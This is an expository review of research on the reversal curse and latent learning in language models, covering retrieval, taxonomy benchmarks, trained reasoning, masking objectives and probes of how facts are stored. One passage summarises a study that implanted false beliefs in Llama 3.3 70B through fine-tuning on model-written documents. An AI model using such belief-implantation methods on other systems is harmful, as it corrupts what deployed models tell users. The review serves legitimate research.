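In September 2025, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues proposed in *Latent learning* that the reversal curse is one case of a broader failure, which they named after a phenomenon seen in rats. Hugh Blodgett introduced the idea of latent learning in 1929, and Edward Tolman developed it in 1948. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze, but ran straight to the right place when they later became hungry or thirsty. Lumen Learning's *Other Types of Learning* describes a group of rats that explored a maze for ten days without a reward. Food appeared on day 11, and by day 12 these rats were as accurate as others that had received food from the start. They must have been learning the layout before they had any use for it.

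Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly fail to do this. In their account, training teaches a model what it needs for the task in the training text, and the model later uses this knowledge only if a question points to it directly or by association. They write a training sequence as

$$[\,x,\; t,\; f(x,t)\,]$$

where x is a text, t is a task and f(x, t) is the right response. Let x be "Plato taught Aristotle" and t be the question "Who did Plato teach?" The same text would also answer another question, t′, "Who taught Aristotle?", but training on t gives the model no practice at it. Lampinen and colleagues predict four results:

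| Question | Text in the prompt | Text not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | right | right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | right | wrong |

A model that answers Plato's question correctly without the text has learned the fact, and if it answers Aristotle's question correctly with the text, it can reverse such a fact. If it still fails on Aristotle's question without the text, it is not applying that ability to the fact it learned. An in-context baseline alone cannot show this, because it does not test whether the model learned the fact.

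To test the prediction, they trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 20,000 invented facts and the reversals of all but 200 of them. An eighth of the training sequences contained both a fact and its reversal, so that the model could learn to reverse a fact in its prompt. They added random words before and after each sentence to prevent exact repeats.

The model recalled the forward facts behind the held-out reversals and could reverse facts in its prompt. On the 200 held-out reversals, it scored close to zero, although it had been trained on 19,800 others. This agrees with what Zhu and colleagues proved for much simpler models.

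*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of training from scratch. It describes left-to-right models trained on synthetic text about symmetric and inverse relations. Given enough examples that showed the logic of a relation, the models learned that logic in a sharp transition. This result may be compatible with that of Lampinen and colleagues, whose model had also learned how relations reverse, since it could reverse a fact given in its prompt. It failed to apply that knowledge to a fact stored in its weights.

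Another of their tests suggests that word order is only part of the problem. They made 4,096 codebooks, each assigning an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. The model saw the definition of each codebook and many messages encoded with it. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message. The model could recite the codes for these symbols when asked for the definition, and could use them when the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition, it was almost always wrong when encoding messages made up of those symbols. The task required no reversal, but the model still could not use codes it had learned only as part of a list.

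### Putting the past text back in the prompt

If a model can use a text flexibly only while the text is in its prompt, then finding the right text and putting it back in the prompt should help. Lampinen and colleagues relate this to episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences, which in people and rats depends partly on a brain region called the hippocampus. Damage to the hippocampus impairs some, but not all, kinds of latent learning.

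They gave the model what they call oracle retrieval, in which the experimenter chooses the documents. In the tests with text, each prompt contained at least one relevant document from the training set, mixed with irrelevant ones. The model had this help in both training and testing, but was not trained to predict the retrieved text. It now did very well on the held-out reversals and on the codebooks.

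Training an ordinary model on much larger batches, to match the extra text, did not help, which makes it less likely that the benefit came from the amount of text. Retrieving only irrelevant documents did not help either, so the benefit came from having the right fact available and not from more varied prompts.

The model also had to learn how to use what it retrieved. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the sequences that contained a fact and its reversal together, accuracy on the held-out reversals fell to about 12%, even with the right document in the prompt. Large pretrained models are presumably good at reversing facts in the prompt because ordinary text contains so many passages that state something and then restate it from another direction.

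The oracle removes the hardest part of the problem, as Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge. A search for "Aristotle" would probably find the sentence that answers "Who taught Aristotle?" Syllogisms are harder, because a search for "gruds" would find the sentence that says gruds are abmes, but not the one that says abmes are rony, which never mentions gruds. Finding that sentence would take a second search, for "abmes".

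They also built a version of the rat experiment, in which a software agent learned to find 15 of the 20 objects in each maze and often passed the other five on the way. Retrieving past episodes made the agent much better at finding those five when asked, but it was still far worse at this than at finding the objects it had trained on. One retrieved episode covers only part of a long route, whereas a single retrieved sentence can contain the whole answer to a reversal.

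### The taxonomy with fewer hints

For models trained from scratch, the researchers enlarged the May 2025 taxonomy to 1,100 entities by copying its structure nine more times. They wrote 11,000 documents and raised the number of options per question from 4 to 64, which reduced chance accuracy to about 1.6%.

They then made two versions of the test to measure how much association had been helping. In one, the wrong options could come from anywhere in the tree. In the other, they came from the same branch as the right option. If the question is what eagles have, a model that has learned only that eagles are bird-like can reject "hooves" but not "webbed feet", since ducks have those.

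When the answer options came from anywhere in the taxonomy, even the model without retrieval did fairly well on reversals. When they came from a single branch, models did worse both with and without retrieval, and the advantage of retrieval became clearer. That advantage was still much smaller than on the simple reversals, probably because the articles contained no clear examples of a fact followed by its reversal.

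In the earlier version of the taxonomy, a wrong option only had to be true of some other entity, which could be in a distant part of the tree. Given this result, some of the above-chance scores after ordinary fine-tuning may reflect a rough idea of where gruds belong rather than the fact that they are abmes.

The main objection to the claim about latent learning is that fine-tuned models sometimes do combine facts from separate documents. In a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, the training texts stated that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. The model could then answer in German when prompted to respond as Latent's AI. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a model may get from the company's name to Pangolin, and from Pangolin to German, by association alone, and that success rates in such experiments are usually low. The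 reply is plausible, but it makes their claim harder to refute, because almost any success at joining two facts could count as association. A fairer test would use questions where the strongest association leads to a wrong answer, as in the syllogisms with "some", and where the model can succeed only by using the facts as stated.

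## Early 2026: Why a second taxonomy was added, and what models did on it

A model may score high after augmentation only because the added texts contained the answers. Reinforcement learning creates a similar problem. The model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. After hundreds of practice questions about gruds and abmes, the model may only have learned more about them.

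To rule out both explanations, researchers need to test the model on facts that it has learned but that the extra training did not cover. Chaudhry and colleagues did this in April 2026 by fine-tuning one model on two invented taxonomies. The in-distribution taxonomy supplied facts, augmented texts and practice questions, while the out-of-distribution one supplied only facts. If a method raises scores on both, the model has learned something it can apply to facts it has merely read, but if only in-distribution scores rise, the gain is tied to those particular facts. Wang and colleagues had used the same logic in 2024, when they excluded 5% of their facts from every conclusion used in training.

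### Small trees, copied fifty times

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google had already trained to reason in writing. Chaudhry and colleagues reduced the 2025 benchmark's tree to 7 categories and made 50 copies with different nonsense names, which gave 350 categories per taxonomy. They kept the tree small because the model had to list every valid answer to a question, and a larger tree would have produced far too many.

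| | In-distribution taxonomy | Out-of-distribution taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| documents stating the facts | 7,140 | 7,140 |
| augmented texts, in the augmentation conditions | yes | none |
| starter prompts for thinking | 10 | none |
| reinforcement-learning prompts | 974 | none |
| held-out test questions | yes | yes |

That is about 20 documents per category. There were also nearly three reinforcement-learning prompts per in-distribution category, so the model had plenty of opportunity to learn about those categories as well as how to answer.

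The trees have the same depth and branching, but differ in their names and in the properties of 5 of the 7 categories. For example, a category may have an ability where its in-distribution counterpart has an attribute. Subcategories inherit these changes, so the differences extend beyond those five categories. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that a model therefore needs good latent generalisation to do well on the out-of-distribution taxonomy.

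### Training the model to think about learned facts

Chaudhry and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the documents from both taxonomies. They mixed in Gemini's original instruction and reasoning data so that the model would not forget how to follow instructions or reason.

Chaudhry and colleagues next fine-tuned their model on examples of the kind of thinking they wanted. A separate Gemini model, the teacher, received each of the 10 starter prompts with the right answer and wrote a monologue as if it were working out the answer from memory. The researchers discarded any monologue that ended in a wrong answer.

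The most important rule in their several pages of instructions to the teacher is that the monologue may include a recalled fact only while it is discussing that fact's subject. Suppose the known facts are "A did B" and "B is related to C", and the question is who did B. A monologue that starts from B may include the fact that B is related to C, but not the fact that A did B. This rule builds the reversal curse into the examples, so they use only recall steps that a model trained on forward facts could perform.

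The monologue starts with the entity in the question and follows facts from there, for example from gruds to abmes to rony. If that doesn't produce an answer, it tries other entities one at a time. The instructions also call for some confident mistakes, followed by corrections. They forbid the phrase "Ah yes!" before a correct guess, because it would show that the writer already knew the answer.

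Chaudhry and colleagues object to augmentation partly because it requires knowing in advance what kinds of inference the task needs. Their own starter prompts also rely on some advance knowledge, since proposing and checking is a remedy for reversals in particular. But the prompts rest on a broader assumption about how models recall facts in general, and they require only ten examples instead of a rewritten version of every document.

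The last stage was reinforcement learning on the 974 prompts. For some, the answer was a conclusion that the documents implied, and for others it was a fact that the documents stated.

### Leakage through thinking

Thinking can leak answers too. Chaudhry and colleagues used a variant of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method. In its basic form, the model reads a question q, writes some thinking z and an answer a, and receives a reward r. Training then moves the weights in the direction

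$$r\,\nabla_\theta \log P(z, a \mid q)$$

The probability that training adjusts includes the model's thinking, so rewarding an answer reinforces everything the model wrote before it, including remarks unrelated to the question. Suppose telk and vorps belong to the out-of-distribution taxonomy, and "vorps include telk" is one of its held-out answers. While practising on a question about gruds, the model might digress and write "vorps include telk". If it then answered the question about gruds correctly, training would make that sentence more probable. Searching the training documents would not reveal this leak, because the model would have written the sentence itself.

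To prevent this, Chaudhry and colleagues began the prompts for each taxonomy with a different prefix. As a result, when the model answered a question about one taxonomy, it considered only entities from that taxonomy, so the rewarded thinking contained nothing about the out-of-distribution taxonomy.

The prefixes don't protect the in-distribution test in the same way, because while training on one question about that taxonomy, the model could still write the held-out answer to another and have it reinforced. The out-of-distribution scores are therefore more reliable evidence. The prefixes may also make the questions slightly easier by indicating which half of the invented facts is relevant.

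### Strict reversals and category holdouts

The 2025 taxonomy grouped all its reversals together, although other facts could help with some of them. Chaudhry and colleagues divided the reversals into strict and non-strict ones.

A non-strict reversal has an answer that the model can also reach by joining other trained facts. Suppose "dorps" means animals, and the documents state:

1. Gruds are a type of dorps.
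2. Dorps include abmes.
3. Abmes include gruds.

One answer to "What do dorps include?" is "gruds". This answer reverses line 1, but it also follows from lines 2 and 3, which the model can use in the order it learned them. Without line 3, the model would have to reverse line 1 to get this answer, so the question would be a strict reversal.

They also split the category holdouts by whether the category is the subject or the target of the question. In these holdouts, the documents state only one fact about the category, such as "Bolps are a type of abmes". When the category is the subject, the question asks what bolps are like, and the model can recall that bolps are abmes, then that abmes are rony. When the category is the target, the question asks what abmes include, and the model has to produce "bolps". The only fact it learned about bolps starts with that word, so these questions should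 be about as hard as strict reversals.

### Scoring a list

Lampinen and colleagues had compared the likelihoods of a few fixed answers, but Chaudhry and colleagues scored the whole list that the model wrote. A model that only associates gruds with similar creatures may also list those creatures' properties, and each one that is false of gruds lowers its score.

Precision is the share of the listed answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that appear in the list. The F1 score combines them:

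$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 alone doesn't show whether a model has inferred anything. For example, a question might have five valid answers, three stated in the training texts and two held out. One model lists the three trained answers and one false answer. Another gets the same F1 by listing one trained answer, both held-out answers and one false answer.

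| Model's list | Precision | Recall | F1 | Trained-answer recall | Held-out recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trained, 1 false | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 trained, 2 held out, 1 false | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The F1 scores are identical, but only the model that found the held-out answers has generalised. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also report recall separately for trained and held-out answers. They record whether the list contains the answer the question was meant to test, and whether the whole list is exactly right (neither list in the table is).

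Because they sample at temperature 1, the same question can produce different lists. They report the score for a single attempt and for the best of several. The best-of-several score shows what the model can produce, but a user who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which attempt to trust.

The main comparison uses F1, which a model can raise just by recalling trained answers better. This is less of a worry because results were similar on the other measures.

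### Results on the two taxonomies

Chaudhry and colleagues compared six conditions: ordinary fine-tuning, augmented fine-tuning, each of these followed by reinforcement learning without thinking, the thinking model, and an in-context baseline with the training documents in its prompt. This time the prompt contained the whole training set instead of a random eighth of it.

Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning or augmentation did poorly at listing answers. Reinforcement learning improved both considerably, even though they still answered without thinking. Chaudhry and colleagues used these stronger versions in the main comparison, so that the thinking model would not win merely because it had this extra training. They also used the same teacher model to write the augmented texts and the starter monologues.

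| Questions | In-distribution taxonomy | Out-of-distribution taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| syllogisms | thinking far ahead of augmentation and about level with the prompt | thinking about as good as in-distribution; augmentation no better than fine-tuning |
| non-strict reversals | thinking far ahead of augmentation | the same pattern as for syllogisms |
| holdouts, category as subject | thinking far ahead of augmentation | the same pattern as for syllogisms |
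| strict reversals | augmentation somewhat ahead of thinking | thinking ahead of augmentation, but far below the prompt |

It is not surprising in itself that thinking worked on the questions a model can answer by joining facts. Balesni and colleagues had already found that models could combine two invented facts if they wrote out the steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes a similar result in the setting of Wang and colleagues, where models had scored zero on facts kept out of every trained conclusion. Accuracy on those facts rose to nearly 100% when training included written intermediate steps.

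The new result is that practice on one taxonomy was enough for models to answer questions about another. The questions were harder in one respect than those of Balesni and colleagues, because a question about gruds contains no hint of abmes.

On strict reversals, augmentation did better than thinking on the in-distribution taxonomy but not on the other. This fits Chaudhry and colleagues' suspicion that the augmented texts contained some of the test questions, but doesn't prove it. Augmentation might also have made the facts easier to use by rephrasing them, without stating the held-out answers, and that benefit would not carry over to another taxonomy either. Searching the augmented texts for the test answers, and scoring those questions separately, would show whether leaked answers explain the advantage.

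The comparison also doesn't settle which method is more useful in practice. Augmentation is meant for the documents a model has to learn, and nobody augmented the out-of-distribution documents here. Its failure on them shows that the model had not learned a general skill of inference. A company with new documents could still augment them, but it would have to rewrite each one before training. With thinking, the company would pay a little more for every question.

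### The fictional celebrities, with thinking

Chaudhry and colleagues also returned to the fictional celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, whose descriptions make strict reversals because no other trained fact links a description to a name. They divided 120 names as follows:

- 30 appeared in both orders, name first and description first.
- 60 appeared only with the name first.
- 30 appeared only with the description first.

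They used 30 of the 60 name-first celebrities for practice, including fewer than five for the starter monologues, and tested the model on the other 30. The practice questions also covered people whose descriptions came before their names in the training texts. This taught the model to answer with little thinking when it had learned a fact in the direction of the question.

To counter the bias towards practised names, the training data also included 120 example requests for a random name with no description. These gave the model practice at producing the names without revealing who matched which description.

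They may not have covered every name. Each example drew its name at random from all 120. If there were only 120 independent draws, the chance that a particular name never came up would be

$$\left(\tfrac{119}{120}\right)^{120} \approx 37\%$$

In that case about 11 of the 30 test names would have had no such practice. Chaudhry and colleagues also added paraphrased versions of the examples, which would have reduced that number if the paraphrases used newly drawn names. Giving each name the same number of examples would have avoided the problem.

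They left augmentation out of this test because a reversed copy of a description would contain the answer. The fine-tuned model failed completely, even with up to 16 attempts. A model guessing uniformly among the 120 names would find the right one within 16 attempts about 12.5% of the time, so the fine-tuned model was evidently not guessing that widely. It may still have favoured the names it had practised giving after descriptions, despite the added examples.

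The model did better with thinking. Its accuracy was low on a single attempt and rose with more attempts, but stayed below that of the model that had the facts in its prompt.

### Proposing names and checking them

One successful answer shows how the thinking model manages a reversal. The question was which record-breaking free-diver had swum with the mythical Kraken. The model first recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect, which ruled her out, and that Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards. It went through 22 people this way before it reached Dominic Mullins and identified him as the free-diver who had swum with the Kraken. It then checked a few more people, including another free-diver, Theodore Sterling, who had reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench but had no connection with the Kraken.

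The model proposed a name, recalled the description in the order it had learned, and compared that description with the question. It never went from a description to a name. GPT-4 had found Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son in much the same way when a prompt told it how, and Chaudhry and colleagues trained a model to do it without such a prompt. The example supports their conclusion that thinking does not give models direct access to a fact in reverse.

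The method can fail if the model never proposes the right name, or if it proposes the name but recalls the wrong description. Even in the successful example, its recall was unreliable. It credited the same mystery series to both Maxwell Alderwood and Anneliese Worley, and the discovery of the same ancient city to both Carter Graystone and Cora Bellingham. It also gave Bridget Marston's restaurant chain to Kyle Northwood, but corrected this at once. A similar mistake about the Kraken could have produced a wrong answer. The starter monologues may have contributed to these errors. They taught the model to make confident mistakes and then correct them, and it may have learned the mistakes better than the corrections.

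Proposing names also works only if there are few of them. In this example, the model considered 28 different people. If it chose 28 of the 120 at random each time and recalled every description perfectly, it would find the answer in 23% of attempts, and at least once in 16 attempts almost 99% of the time. With 120,000 names, about one attempt in 4,300 would succeed. A model could do much better by proposing divers first, but most of the people it considered here had no connection to diving.

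Evidence from real facts also suggests that proposing an answer is harder than checking one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled the answers to 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones. When 13 models chose answers from a list instead, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of them and about equally hard for the other four. The paper interprets this as awareness of the association in both directions. But a model that sees the right name among the options can also check it in the forward direction, as in Lin and colleagues' 2024 multiple-choice experiments.

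Practice on the celebrities could have leaked information about the test names. While looking for one person, the model might name another from the test set, and a correct final answer would reinforce whatever it wrote about both. Chaudhry and colleagues did not use separate prefixes for the practice and test names, but they argue that leakage probably didn't matter. The single-attempt score was very close to that on strict reversals in the out-of-distribution taxonomy, where separate prefixes prevented leakage. This is reassuring, but the two tests use different material and may differ in difficulty, so a leak could have raised the celebrity score to the same level. Repeating the test with a separate prefix for the 30 test names would be a more direct check.

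### How far "out-of-distribution" reaches

The out-of-distribution taxonomy has new facts, but its questions have the same form as the practice questions. Whether that is a large shift depends on the standard. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, would call a similar test in-distribution. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve equations on strings of digits. Given the code of a function f and an output y, the model had to find inputs x for which f(x) = y. It practised on 18 functions. To check whether it had learned the task at all, Pang and Wang tested it on 6 other functions, with questions of the same kind and size, and it scored about 90%.

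The model was then tested on harder questions. In training, it had to find two solutions to each question, with outputs of 4 to 6 digits. It still scored above 80% when it had to find three to six solutions, but only 6% when the inputs and outputs had different lengths, which they never did in training.

The model's reasoning also changed. On familiar kinds of question, it worked backwards through the function step by step 85% of the time. On the three harder sets, it did so less than half the time and otherwise tried whole strings, often until it ran out of space. The same could happen to a model that has learned to search a taxonomy of 7 categories and then has to search a much larger one. Chaudhry and colleagues kept the answer lists short, which avoided one of the changes that Pang and Wang tested, although that change reduced performance the least.

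The choice of practice questions also matters. When half of them used functions with only one solution, Pang and Wang's model kept to step-by-step reasoning much more often on the harder sets, and its accuracy rose. This is a little surprising, because all the test questions asked for several solutions. It suggests that changing the 974 practice prompts could make the thinking model more or less robust than it appears.

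Another way to describe the shift is to ask whether the individual steps are new or only their combination. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, give the example of a model that has learned to translate from English to French and from French to German. By writing the French first, it can translate from English to German without having seen a single example. Their analysis covers changes in the steps too. In simplified form, the expected error on a task with T steps satisfies

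$$R_{\text{task}} \le C \sum_{i=1}^{T} \left( R_i + d_i \right)$$

Here $R_i$ is the error on step $i$ under training conditions, and $d_i$ limits how much that error can grow when the conditions change. $C$ depends on the number of tokens in a step but not on the number of steps.

The out-of-distribution taxonomy mostly tests new combinations. The model has learned each fact from the documents, and the steps are of a familiar kind, from a category to its parent and from the parent to a property. Changing the properties in five categories also alters the steps themselves modestly, so some of the $d_i$ may be above zero. $T$ stays the same because the trees have the same depth, so the test can't show how quickly errors build up over longer chains.

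The inequality also helps explain why strict reversals remain difficult. It applies to tasks that a model can break down into steps it has learned, and no chain of forward facts leads from the Kraken to Dominic Mullins. The model can create a chain by proposing names and checking them, but this takes a step for nearly every name it tries, and each step adds another chance of a recall error.

Evidence on longer chains is mixed. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, models trained to write out their steps could handle longer sequences of operations than those in their training data, as long as the text kept track of the current state. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) reports the opposite for problems about paths through a graph. A small model trained on written step-by-step proofs did well at familiar depths but poorly on deeper problems, because it had relied on shortcuts in the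 local structure of the graph. Models that passed information between steps internally, rather than in words, generalised to greater depths. Neither result shows what Gemini would do with a deeper taxonomy, which would be fairly easy to build. The answers could still be short if the questions asked about categories near the bottom.

All these results on the two taxonomies come from one base model, which could already reason before the experiment. None of the six conditions let it think without the starter monologues and the reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Thinking can help a model recall ordinary facts even without special training, and some of the gain may have come from that.

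*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from another family of models. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions about rare facts that it had got wrong, then tested it on common facts that it had also got wrong. The two sets used different relations. Recall of the common facts rose from 0% to 10.1% after reinforcement learning, but only to 0.96% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On a larger Qwen3 model, the scores were 7.05% and 0.64%. The starting score was 0% because Zhang and colleagues selected questions the model had failed, so it might have got a few right on a second try by luck. But luck probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because the gain from fine-tuning was much smaller.

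Zhang and colleagues also varied the training. Fine-tuning the model once on its own correct answers brought recall to only 2.4%. Repeating the cycle, with new answers from the latest version of the model each time, brought it to 9.62%, almost as high as reinforcement learning. This suggests that ten starter monologues alone would have achieved little, and that the repeated practice was important. But they tested facts that pretraining texts state often, so their result concerns the recall of known facts. It doesn't show that a Qwen model would learn to infer unstated facts by practising on a different taxonomy.

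## 2026: What a correct or failed reversal says about how a fact is stored

A model that can complete both "gruds are a type of …" and "abmes include …" may have stored the fact once, in a form it can use in either direction, or twice, with a separate entry for each direction. Its answers would be the same in both cases. In 2026 some researchers looked inside models to find out which, while others showed that a model can fail a question about a fact it has learned very well. Interpreting either result requires some idea of what knowing a fact involves beyond repeating it.

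### Standards for belief and knowledge

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for belief in a model's internal activity and not only in its answers. They ask whether a model marks sentences internally as true or false, and whether these marks affect what it writes. They propose four requirements, each of which a marker can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

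- Accuracy: the marker is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it agrees with itself across logically related sentences and across rewordings.
- Uniformity: it works the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model's output depends on it, so changing the marker changes the output accordingly.

Reversal tests mainly bear on coherence. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should believe just as strongly that the dog is to the left of the cup. Their example involves judging a sentence, whereas a reversal test usually requires the model to produce a name. The recall questions in a reversal test bear on accuracy, at least within the invented world. Testing uniformity would require many kinds of relation, and testing use would require intervening inside the model.

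Coherence alone is also weak evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a marker for what most Westerners believe could be as coherent as a marker for truth. Similarly, a model trained on both directions of a fact will answer coherently even if nothing inside it connects the two.

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) translates definitions from epistemology into conditions on language models. In the strictest version, a model believes p only if it is confident of p, believes everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that contradicts p. It knows p if it believes p in this sense and p is true. By this definition, a single failed reversal shows that the model does not know the fact. People would fail this test too, since nobody believes every consequence of the axioms of arithmetic. A looser definition, taken from the philosopher J. L. Austin, requires only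 that the model probably believes the relevant consequences, and a reversal would nearly always be relevant. Strictly speaking, tests on invented facts can at most show belief under either definition, because a model cannot know that gruds are abmes if there are no gruds.

Fine-tuning can produce something that behaves much like belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 model-written documents for each. After training on documents that said cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, a model would use the wrong temperature in code for a smart oven. Models also kept to most of the implanted facts when another model argued against them in a debate. The least plausible facts were less deeply implanted. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems,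 but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Varied documents worked better than paraphrases of a single description. But that description could include the fact's implications, so some of the consequences the model drew may have been in its training texts, as with augmentation. This is less likely for the most remote consequences, such as how the false law of gravity affects estimates of how easy exoplanets are to find.

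*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives the most useful standard for deciding whether a model stores a fact as one entry or two. It applies the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, in which a system tacitly knows a fact if one internal mechanism, a "causal common factor", produces all the answers that depend on that fact. A system that has memorised each question with its answer may behave identically, but an intervention can tell the two apart, because altering the common mechanism changes all the answers, while altering one memorised pair changes only that pair. Budding cites an experiment in which researchers edited the city that a model had stored for the Eiffel Tower, and its answers to differently worded prompts also changed.

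The same method would work for reversals. A researcher could take a model that answers in both directions, edit it so that its output changes from "gruds are abmes" to "gruds are vorps", and then ask it what abmes include. If it still answers "gruds", it stores the answer to the reversed question separately.

### Three training objectives

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared three objectives. One was ordinary next-token prediction, and another was masked language modelling, which BERT uses. The third adapts masking to left-to-right models. Each training example contains a copy of the sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the full sentence:

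*___ are a type of abmes. Gruds are a type of abmes.*

Only the second sentence counts towards training, so the model has to predict "gruds" after reading "abmes". At test time it gets a reversed question with no blanked copy.

They used four datasets from earlier studies: the random facts about 1,000 entities, the nonsense comparisons, the fictional celebrities and the taxonomy. They trained small models from scratch on the random facts. For the other three datasets, they fine-tuned BERT-Large (340 million weights) with masking and Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion weights) with the two left-to-right objectives. Models trained with next-token prediction scored near zero on held-out reversals, and models trained with either kind of masking did better.

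| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Blanked copy, then full sentence | Either method, source never blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| random facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

BERT and Gemma differ in much more than their objective, so the lower scores in the second column don't show that blanked copies are the worse method. The two methods did equally well on the random facts, where the difference in pretraining has no effect.

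In the last column, which is the most important, the models still practised filling in relations and targets, but the source was always visible. With the blanked-copy method, the model had to write "gruds" at the start of the second sentence, but it could copy the word from the first. It had no practice at working out the source from the target, and reversal failed completely. The researchers left the taxonomy out of this comparison because the change has no clear equivalent there.

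Coda-Forno and colleagues then tried the opposite, training a masked model to predict the source and the relation but never the target. It scored 0% on the forward question, the equivalent of "gruds are a type of ___". The model had repeatedly received "abmes" as input during training but had not learned to produce it as an answer. The reversal curse therefore looks like one case of a more general limit, that a model learns to produce only what it was trained to predict. Many fine-tuning pipelines train models to predict the answers but not the questions, and Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that this may leave models poor at producing anything that appeared only in a question.

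Good reversal scores might also have come from a crude association between two names, regardless of the relation. To check, the researchers kept the relation and swapped the names, testing whether a model that had learned that femp are more dangerous than glon would complete "glon are more dangerous than ___" with "femp". It never did, unlike BERT in 2020. The same check on the random facts also gave 0%, but that result is less convincing because every entity in that dataset is the source of a fact for every relation. The swapped question therefore had its own correct answer, which the model had learned.

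### One entry or two

To see how the successful models stored a fact and its reversal, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal activity just as they were about to answer each question. They looked inside the feed-forward parts of each layer, which earlier research describes as a kind of memory. Each state is a long list of numbers, and the cosine distance between two states u and v is

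$$d(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The distance between two states is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Averaged over 20 facts, the state for a reversed question was far from the state for the forward question. In the masked model, it was about as far away as the state for an unrelated fact.

If the model had a single entry for both directions, the two states would probably be closer than that. But the evidence is not strong, because a state that is about to produce "abmes" has to differ from one that is about to produce "gruds", wherever the information comes from. A model could therefore read one entry in two ways and still end up in two distant states.

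Distant states might also be connected by a consistent rule. In some models, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". If there were a similar step from any fact to its reversal, subtracting one state from the other would leave a recognisable pattern. Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore computed

$$\Delta_{\text{rev}} = \text{fact}_1 - \text{reversal}_1, \qquad \Delta_{\text{other}} = \text{fact}_1 - \text{fact}_2$$

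and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that weighs up the numbers in a vector, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. The second fact shared a source with the first, shared a relation with it, or was unrelated. With the blanked-copy method, the probe could not distinguish reversals from unrelated facts or from facts with the same relation. With masked language modelling, it mostly failed to distinguish them from facts with the same source.

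They infer from this that both methods store the forward and reversed directions as separate entries. They add that the probe detects only linear structure, so a nonlinear rule might still connect the two.

The probe would also miss some linear rules. Suppose four facts have the states (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the model reverses a fact by rotating its state a quarter-turn anticlockwise. Subtracting each reversed state from the original gives (1, −1), (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). These differences average to zero, so the probe would detect no shared direction, even though the same rotation produces every reversal. The result does count against a rule that adds the same vector to every state, like the step from "man" to "king".

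The distance measurement and the probe also give different results for how the models arrange their facts. Facts with the same source are closer together under the blanked-copy method, but the probe shows stronger grouping by entity in the masked model. The evidence that the entries are separate is therefore stronger than the evidence for any account of how they are organised, and an intervention of the kind Budding describes would further support the claim that they are separate.

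Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that the masked model could be said to generalise, since it answers correctly and respects the relation. They call the question of separate memories "an implementation debate". That is fair for someone who only needs right answers. The question matters more when a fact changes, because a model with separate memories could learn the new fact in one direction and still give the old answer in the other.

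### When the form of the question is the problem

A failed reversal is just as hard to interpret. In October, *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) showed that a model can learn a fact and still fail a forward question about it because of how the question is laid out.

They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on 1,000 invented countries and their capitals. One copy's training data contained only statements ("The capital of A is B."), while the other's gave the same facts in five forms, including a question with its answer, an instruction and a line like "Capital of A: B". They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. The table shows the share of new capitals that each copy produced, averaged over eight runs.

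| Form of the request | Earlier practice with statements only | Earlier practice with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

Only the request in the first row had the same form as the training statements. The list form in the second row never appeared in either stage. The models were trained identically on the new facts, so the gap between 0.0% and 97.7% must come from what they had learned earlier.

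Training the first copy four times as long on the new facts left its score on the list form at zero. Earlier practice helped even when it taught wrong capitals (63.9%) or covered currencies (90.0%), so the models were learning something about the form that did not depend on particular facts. Showing just 5% of the new facts in the five forms raised the list-form score for the rest to 38.1%, while showing that 5% in ordinary paraphrases raised it to only 0.3%.

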